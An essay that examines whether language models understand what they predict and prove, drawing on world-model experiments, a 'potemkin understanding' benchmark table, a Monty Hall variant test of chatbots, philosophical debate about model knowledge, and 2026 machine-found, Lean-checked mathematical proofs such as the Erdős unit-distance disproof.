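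Researchers simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on the positions of the planets at regular intervals. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, but it predicted the force at other points poorly. The formula that best fitted these predictions was nonsensical, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used.

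A more general test is based on the idea that a model that has learned how a domain works should rely on this when it generalises from a few examples. For Othello, researchers can label every board position 0 or 1 at random, show the model a few labelled games and see how it labels others. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues measured both, because a model that gave every game the same label would meet the first condition. They found that Othello models, which had learned to predict legal moves, tended to treat positions as alike if the same next moves were legal, even if the boards differed. So a model can represent the board internally, as the earlier experiments showed, and yet not rely on that representation for a new task.

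The orbit model learned only from coordinates, while a language model is trained on many accounts of Newton's law and can state it. But the experiment does refute the general assumption that a system which predicts well must have found the principle behind what it predicts. The method may also help developers, since models that did better on the general test also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the state of the domain.

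We can't conclude that the orbit model understood nothing about planets. Kepler did not have Newton's law, but few people would say he had no understanding of orbits. Chen and colleagues suggest that one system's understanding can be deeper than another's if it contains more fundamental principles, from which the other's follow. By this measure, Newton understood orbits more deeply than Kepler did. The model had something closer to Kepler's predictions but, as far as anyone knows, not his ellipses.

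### Concepts that models can define but not use

Language models can state a great many principles, so researchers can ask whether they also apply them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the question of why we trust exams. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if only a person with the correct interpretation would get them all right. In symbols, let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have, and f* the correct one. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions such that

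if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

This guarantee holds only for interpretations in F. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, yet answer the keystone questions correctly and get many others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the façades that supposedly made empty villages look real. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked about its answer, it replied that the word didn't rhyme.

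The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. The models defined 94.2 per cent of the concepts correctly. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to say whether something was an example, to produce an example under certain constraints, and to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. The table gives the percentage failure rates. Guessing would get half the answers right on the first task, so the researchers doubled its error rate, and 100 means no better than chance.

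| Model | Recognise | Produce | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 39 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 | 38 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 57 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 66 | 62 | 52 |
| All | 55 | 40 | 40 |

On the first task, the models got about 28 per cent of the answers wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, did not do clearly better than the others.

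A rough calculation shows that a correct definition from such a model is almost no evidence that the model can use the concept. Suppose that a model defines 94 out of 100 concepts correctly but can use only 60. Even if it defines all 60 of the concepts it can use, it also defines 34 of the 40 it can't. A correct definition is then at most 1/0.85, or about 1.2, times as likely when the model can use the concept as when it can't.

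The claim that a definition is a keystone for people is one of the paper's weak points. Ryle's chess pupil could recite every maxim and still played badly, and many students can define the sunk-cost fallacy and then sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. The paper describes the models' failures as irreconcilable with any human way of understanding the concept. This is convincing for the rhyme, since a person who can explain the scheme and hear that a word doesn't fit would probably not have chosen it, but less convincing for a difficult concept from game theory. Some of the labels also involve judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias.

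All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the failure rates in the table may be far too high for current models. But the argument about keystones does not depend on these rates, because a newer model may still misunderstand things in ways that no exam for people was designed to detect.

### A goat after the apocalypse

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying what scientists know but don't write down. In the early days of one kind of laser, people who followed the circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with the successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short enough for the laser to work, though the reason the length mattered wasn't widely understood until later. Language models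 learn from what people have written, so they would have missed this technique at the time.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models fail on anything people haven't yet discussed in writing. To test this, they changed the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. You should then switch, because that raises your chance of getting the car from one in three to two in three. In the new version, the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, and the question is whether the contestant should switch.

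In late April 2025 they put this to 20 chatbots, including ChatGPT o3, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. If the contestant wants a goat, staying with the first door gives a two-in-three chance of getting one. They also asked people, after explaining the original problem to them. All ten who gave usable answers considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

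The comparison is small. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and left out four, two of them because they were only a yes or no, though they admit that they may not have asked clearly for an explanation. The chatbots may also have taken the question for a puzzle with a standard answer, as a mathematics teacher might. But as Grice would have pointed out, people don't usually mention an apocalypse for no reason, and a good listener would wonder why the question included one. Two of the ten people whose replies were counted thought that the remaining doors had equal chances, a mistake that none of the chatbots made.

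Collins and Thorne expected models to answer the goat problem correctly within a year or two, because the models would learn from their paper. In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, and it recommended switching even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne suspect that it had picked up discussions of Fraser's example. They may be right, but one of their own observations counts against this. Collins invented a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT answered perfectly, which Collins and Thorne call a puzzle. If nobody had written about that version, the simplest explanation is that the model had learned something general about how clues reveal where the goats are.

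Some other failures occur because a problem has been discussed too much. When asked about a cat that was dead when it was put in the box, GPT-4o said that it had a 50 per cent chance of being alive. So many people have written about Schrödinger's cat, which is both alive and dead until someone looks, that GPT-4o gave the usual answer even though this cat was already dead.

### Do models know anything?

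People often describe these failures as a model not using what it knows, but researchers disagree about whether models know anything. In 2024 Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to do certain tasks, and that they may also have some of the knowledge of the world that people have. A world model would give them this second kind of knowledge. According to Chen and colleagues, Yildirim and Paul use the term for a representation that preserves the structure of things and processes in the world and affects behaviour. Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied that language models don't know anything. They argue that Yildirim and Paul treat a model as an agent when it is only a model, and wrongly suggest that a system could come to understand causes merely by learning to predict.

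The experiments support each side on a different point. The Othello network has a small world model in Yildirim and Paul's sense, while the orbit network shows that a model can predict well without grasping causes. The objection that only an agent can know things is harder to test. A street map contains a town's layout, but we don't say that the map knows the town. A language model plainly holds a great deal of knowledge in the sense that Popper's tables do. If knowing requires a knower, the question is whether a model can believe, doubt and act.

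Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, also appeals to Popper and argues that whatever knowledge chatbots have does not guide what they do. A chatbot can state the rules of chess perfectly, including some that amateurs don't know, but sooner or later it may make an illegal move when it plays. According to Broersen, the chatbot learned to describe the rules from texts about rules and learned to play from records of games, and nothing connects the two abilities. With more training the chatbot will play better, but only because the people who wrote its training texts knew the rules and followed them.

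To argue that a language model's statements are not connected to its behaviour, Broersen imagines a model trained on books that state the rules of chess wrongly but record correct games. It would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. But people can be in this position too. Many English speakers learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition, and will say so if asked, but the rule has no influence on their speech. This doesn't mean that their other beliefs have no influence either. Similarly, the thought experiment shows that training can produce a model whose statements conflict with its behaviour, but not that the two are unconnected in every model.

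Researchers could test whether a connection exists by changing what a model's internal states encode about a rule and seeing whether its play changes. The experiment on the Golden Gate Bridge feature had roughly this form, and changing a single internal state influenced what the model said on quite different subjects. Models that write out their reasoning may have another connection, because a rule they have just written down becomes part of the text they continue. Millière and Buckner warn against relying on this. In some experiments, the logic of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right.

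*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and splits this into two questions. The first is whether a model has internal representations of the world. The paper checks five conditions from philosophical theories, which require that internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. It finds good evidence for all five. The second question is whether a model has stable dispositions to act, and here the evidence is inconclusive. Models behave in games in ways that suggest plans, but what they say can change with the wording of a question. Someone who believes the bat is in the garage will go there to get it, say it's there when asked in various ways, and be surprised if it's missing. We don't yet know how much of this pattern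 a model would have to show to count as having beliefs.

Finding a belief inside a model is also harder than finding a representation of a bridge. Researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's internal states whether a statement is true. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the training statements, the probes did worse than chance. The probes had probably learned to detect something that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

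### What odd failures show

Critics often cite simple mistakes as evidence that language models understand nothing. For example, a model that can solve hard mathematical problems may wrongly answer a trick question about whether a kilogram of feathers is lighter than a kilogram of metal. Critics say that anyone who understood weight would not make that mistake.

But people make plenty of mistakes about things they understand. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. They find it easier to check whether a rule about the drinking age has been broken than to check a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models made the same kinds of error on the same kinds of problem. Researchers studying one model's internal workings found a part that processed the logical form of an argument correctly,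 while other parts, which responded to what the argument was about, could override it. We don't conclude that people can't reason because they make these errors, so we can't conclude it about models either.

The goat and the rhyme are different, because few people would make those mistakes. They still aren't decisive, because the argument about keystones also weakens what we can conclude from failures. When a pupil gets an easy question wrong, we expect him to get harder ones wrong too, because people's abilities go together in familiar ways. If a model's abilities don't go together in those ways, we can infer little about the rest of what it can do from one silly mistake or one good definition. To find out whether a model understands weight, we have to ask it many questions about weight, in unfamiliar forms, and see how the errors are distributed.

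If the errors disappear when the question is rephrased, they may be like slips of the tongue. If a model handles the usual cases but fails whenever a small change makes the usual answer wrong, it was probably relying on the usual answer. The replies about the apocalypse seem to fit this second pattern, at least for the chatbots of early 2025. People can notice that a quick answer doesn't fit and think again. Beckmann and Queloz regard this ability to override shortcuts in favour of a few general principles as a main reason for trusting human understanding. If a model did the same without anyone pointing out the mistake, that would be good evidence that it understands.

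A language model holds a vast amount of knowledge and its sentences have their ordinary meaning, though philosophers dispute whether it knows anything. It can handle many questions that nobody prepared it for, but small changes to a familiar question have misled models that answered the original correctly. If understanding doesn't require consciousness, models understand some things at least in part, but success on one task doesn't reliably show which things they understand.

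## A proof found and checked by machines

In most of the tests in the last section, the researchers already knew the right answers. In 2026 language models solved many mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve, and other programs checked some of the proofs. A model cannot have copied an answer that is new to everyone, so such an answer seems to be better evidence of understanding than a good exam mark.

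### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Take 10,000 points in a square grid, 100 by 100, with neighbouring points one unit apart. Most points have four others at that distance, which makes 19,800 pairs. Erdős saw that a different choice of unit gives more pairs. If the unit is five grid spacings, a point has partners five places along its row or column, and also three places in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have twelve partners, which makes 56,248 pairs.

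In a bigger grid you can pick a distance that occurs in even more ways, so the number of partners goes on rising, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. If u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, he thought that for any fixed δ greater than 0, however small,

u(n) < n¹⁺ᵟ

once n is large enough. He offered $300 for a proof or a disproof, and raised the prize to $500 in 1995, according to The Washington Post.

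In May 2026 a model at OpenAI proved him wrong. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of as many points as you like with more than n¹⁺ᵟ pairs. The proof relies on class field theory, a difficult part of number theory that seems unrelated to dots on paper. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was a general one, not built to search through proof strategies, and that OpenAI was trying it out on a collection of Erdős's problems.

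In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided another of the company's models in rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London who has spent years on such translations, says in a post reproduced on skybrian-links that a year earlier, translating the class field theory alone would have seemed a fantasy.

### Three lines of Lean

Mathematicians rely on far more theorems than they can check for themselves. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", which Lean helps to relieve. Suppose that p stands for "the door is open" and q for "the milk is warm", and that we have a proof, h, of "p and q". We want to prove "q and p". Leaving out the line that states the theorem, the proof in Lean is:

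```
apply And.intro
· exact h.right
· exact h.left
```

The first line uses the rule that a proof of q and a proof of p together prove "q and p", which leaves two goals, q and then p. The second line proves q with the right-hand part of h, and the third proves p with the left-hand part. Lean checks each line against the current goal. If we swap the last two lines, the second line gives a proof of p where the goal is q, and Lean rejects it.

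Longer proofs work in the same way. Commands such as "apply" may run complicated programs, and a language model may have written the commands, but they only produce a candidate proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the candidate against fixed rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, that only the kernel has to be trustworthy, which makes the design suitable for proofs by AI. A different checker can also check the proof, in case the kernel has a fault.

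Searle's man could do the kernel's work by hand and establish one theorem after another without any idea of what they were about. Logicians have shown that the kernel's rules lead only from truths to truths, so handling symbols is enough to guarantee that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem we had in mind. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A mathematician would see at once that the writer had meant positive numbers. A slip that made a hard theorem easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would approve the proof.

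Checking the statement can be a lot of work. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. According to Buzzard, the theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most exotic groups.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it reported progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error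 had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended.

None of those three came with Lean code. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts did, but the code does not always cover the main result. On Xena, Buzzard counts about 38 of the 290 theorems with code for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume that it does.

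### Finder, checker and readers

Each of the three parties to such a proof may have something the others lack. The checker holds knowledge of logic the way a refrigerator holds knowledge of cooling, because its designers built the rules into it. It understands nothing, and it cannot identify which step of a proof is interesting or detect that somebody has left zero in by mistake.

A checked proof holds knowledge even if nobody reads it, like Popper's machine-printed tables, because a reliable process produced it and somebody could decipher it. People who trust the checker can know that the theorem is true without knowing why, and can use it in their own work as a navigator uses a logarithm. This was already common. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians routinely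 invoke theorems they haven't fully digested. But in the past, somebody had usually understood each part of a proof, if only its author.

Many mathematicians regard this understanding as the purpose of their work. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of new understanding, because people could do it only by finding new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If a machine supplies the solution directly, those later steps may never happen.

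In an essay from the month before, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) goes into more detail. He divides the work on a problem into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians accept and absorb it, and it becomes part of the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two the most. He suggests that authors who could not give a clear, expert talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a program has verified it. Treating such a proof as incomplete is a reasonable rule for journals, whose readers want to learn something, but the claim is literally false, since nothing is missing from the proof.

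People can also come to understand a proof they did not find. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable as cheaply as possible. It can list the possible cables from cheapest to most expensive and lay each one unless its two towns are already connected. This always gives the cheapest network, which computer scientists call a minimum spanning tree, but doubling the length of the list more than doubles the work of sorting it. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method whose work grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. Earlier methods achieved this only by making random choices. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), itself produced with AI, already cites the new method.

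In a passage that Scott Aaronson quoted on his blog that month, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. It is hard to simplify a proof without seeing which parts are essential, so they very probably understand it, and their readers can too. Max Weinreich thinks this division of labour will not last. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, and that people who pass on proofs AI has both written and explained become mere messengers. He may be right about those people, but Khanna and his colleagues did more than pass on a proof.

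### Does finding a proof take understanding?

Nobody doubts that people can understand proofs they did not find. The question about the model is the reverse, whether it could find a proof without understanding it. The argument that it could not goes like this:

1. No human text contained the proof.
2. So the model did not copy it.
3. There are far too many possible proofs for the model to have come upon this one by chance.
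4. So something in the model led it towards ideas that would work, and in a person we would call that understanding.

The first step is safe for a problem that had been open for eighty years. Problems that people had solved privately also provide evidence. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Tao reports that for seven of them, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable solution. Weinreich describes how the mathematician Ronnie Cheng gave an AI system called Danus a problem he had solved but not yet published, and it wrote a proof equivalent to his. The model that refuted Erdős's conjecture did use class field theory, which is in many textbooks, but a human author would have used it too. On the library view, the words and methods came from those books, but no book contained their combination.

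A small calculation supports the third step. Suppose there are ten possible next steps at each point in a proof. A machine that had tested a trillion proofs a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁹, enough to cover every proof of up to 29 steps. Research proofs are much longer when every step is written out, so a model that finds them must be good at selecting which steps to try.

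One argument against is that this sense may amount to very little if something else corrects the mistakes. A generator that is often wrong can still produce only correct proofs if a checker throws the others away. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found an important proof in this way. It settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, by deriving equations from other equations until it reached the one it needed. Its proof was also new, and few people would say that EQP understood algebra. Machines can therefore produce proofs without understanding, at least in a corner of mathematics where everything is a short equation.

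Language models search as well. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes a model working on a problem for first-year students. It writes a proof, finds a flaw, fails to repair it and starts from scratch, until something works. Vatter compares this to tunnelling out of prison with a spoon, and would expect a person to sense when an attempt was nearly right. But he also describes a model that outlined a good solution to a problem that takes years of study, so models aren't this clumsy at everything.

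People search too, and they often come to understand things that way. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the second set went up by 6 each time. He then found, by trial alone, that the same thing happens with higher powers, where the last row always repeats a single number. He didn't prove the theorem, but he had learned something he could use on other problems. So searching does not count against a model. It matters more whether the model, too, can use what it has found.

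### How to tell

The most useful evidence would therefore come from questioning the model after it has found the proof. For the points on a sheet, we could ask what happens on the surface of a sphere, or if we measure distance along streets instead of in a straight line. If the model grasped why the new arrangements beat the grid, it should be able to tell which of these changes would ruin the idea. We could also plant a false step in the proof and ask what still follows, without letting the model use a checker. A system that had only stumbled on the proof would have to start searching again for each question. The questions would have to be unpublished, as in First Proof, or the model might have read the answers.

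We would also need to know how much searching was involved. Tao complains that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the computing they used. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced ten results a few months before the 722 manuscripts, puts the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000 at the company's prices, which does not suggest an enormous search. In October the model made progress on about 9 per cent of its problems. Blind search would have made almost none, so the low rate isn't evidence against understanding. The model probably has a real grasp of the subject if the right idea usually turned up in the first few attempts, but more of the success is due to the checker if it turned up once in many thousands.

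The models' explanations of their proofs are also evidence of how well they understand them. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often spend a long time on trivialities and hurry past the most original part. Someone who understood a proof would normally know which part was hard. This counts slightly against the models, because good mathematicians can also write badly and Tao expects the writing to improve. Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that mathematicians should get academic credit for a "motivated explanation". He means this for people, but writing such an explanation would also be a good test for a model. A reader who followed it should be able to solve the next problem alone.

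On present evidence, blind search cannot explain the new proofs. EQP is a poor comparison for a model that can work in geometry, algebra and computer science. The models more likely search with considerable judgement about what is worth trying. If understanding doesn't require consciousness, that judgement is part of understanding, but a finished proof doesn't show how far the judgement extends.

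A checked proof contains knowledge whether or not anyone reads it, and its symbols mean what mathematicians use them to mean. Lean can check proofs that nobody prepared it for, but it understands nothing. The model answered a question that no person had been able to answer, and it probably understands some of the mathematics, unless understanding requires consciousness.
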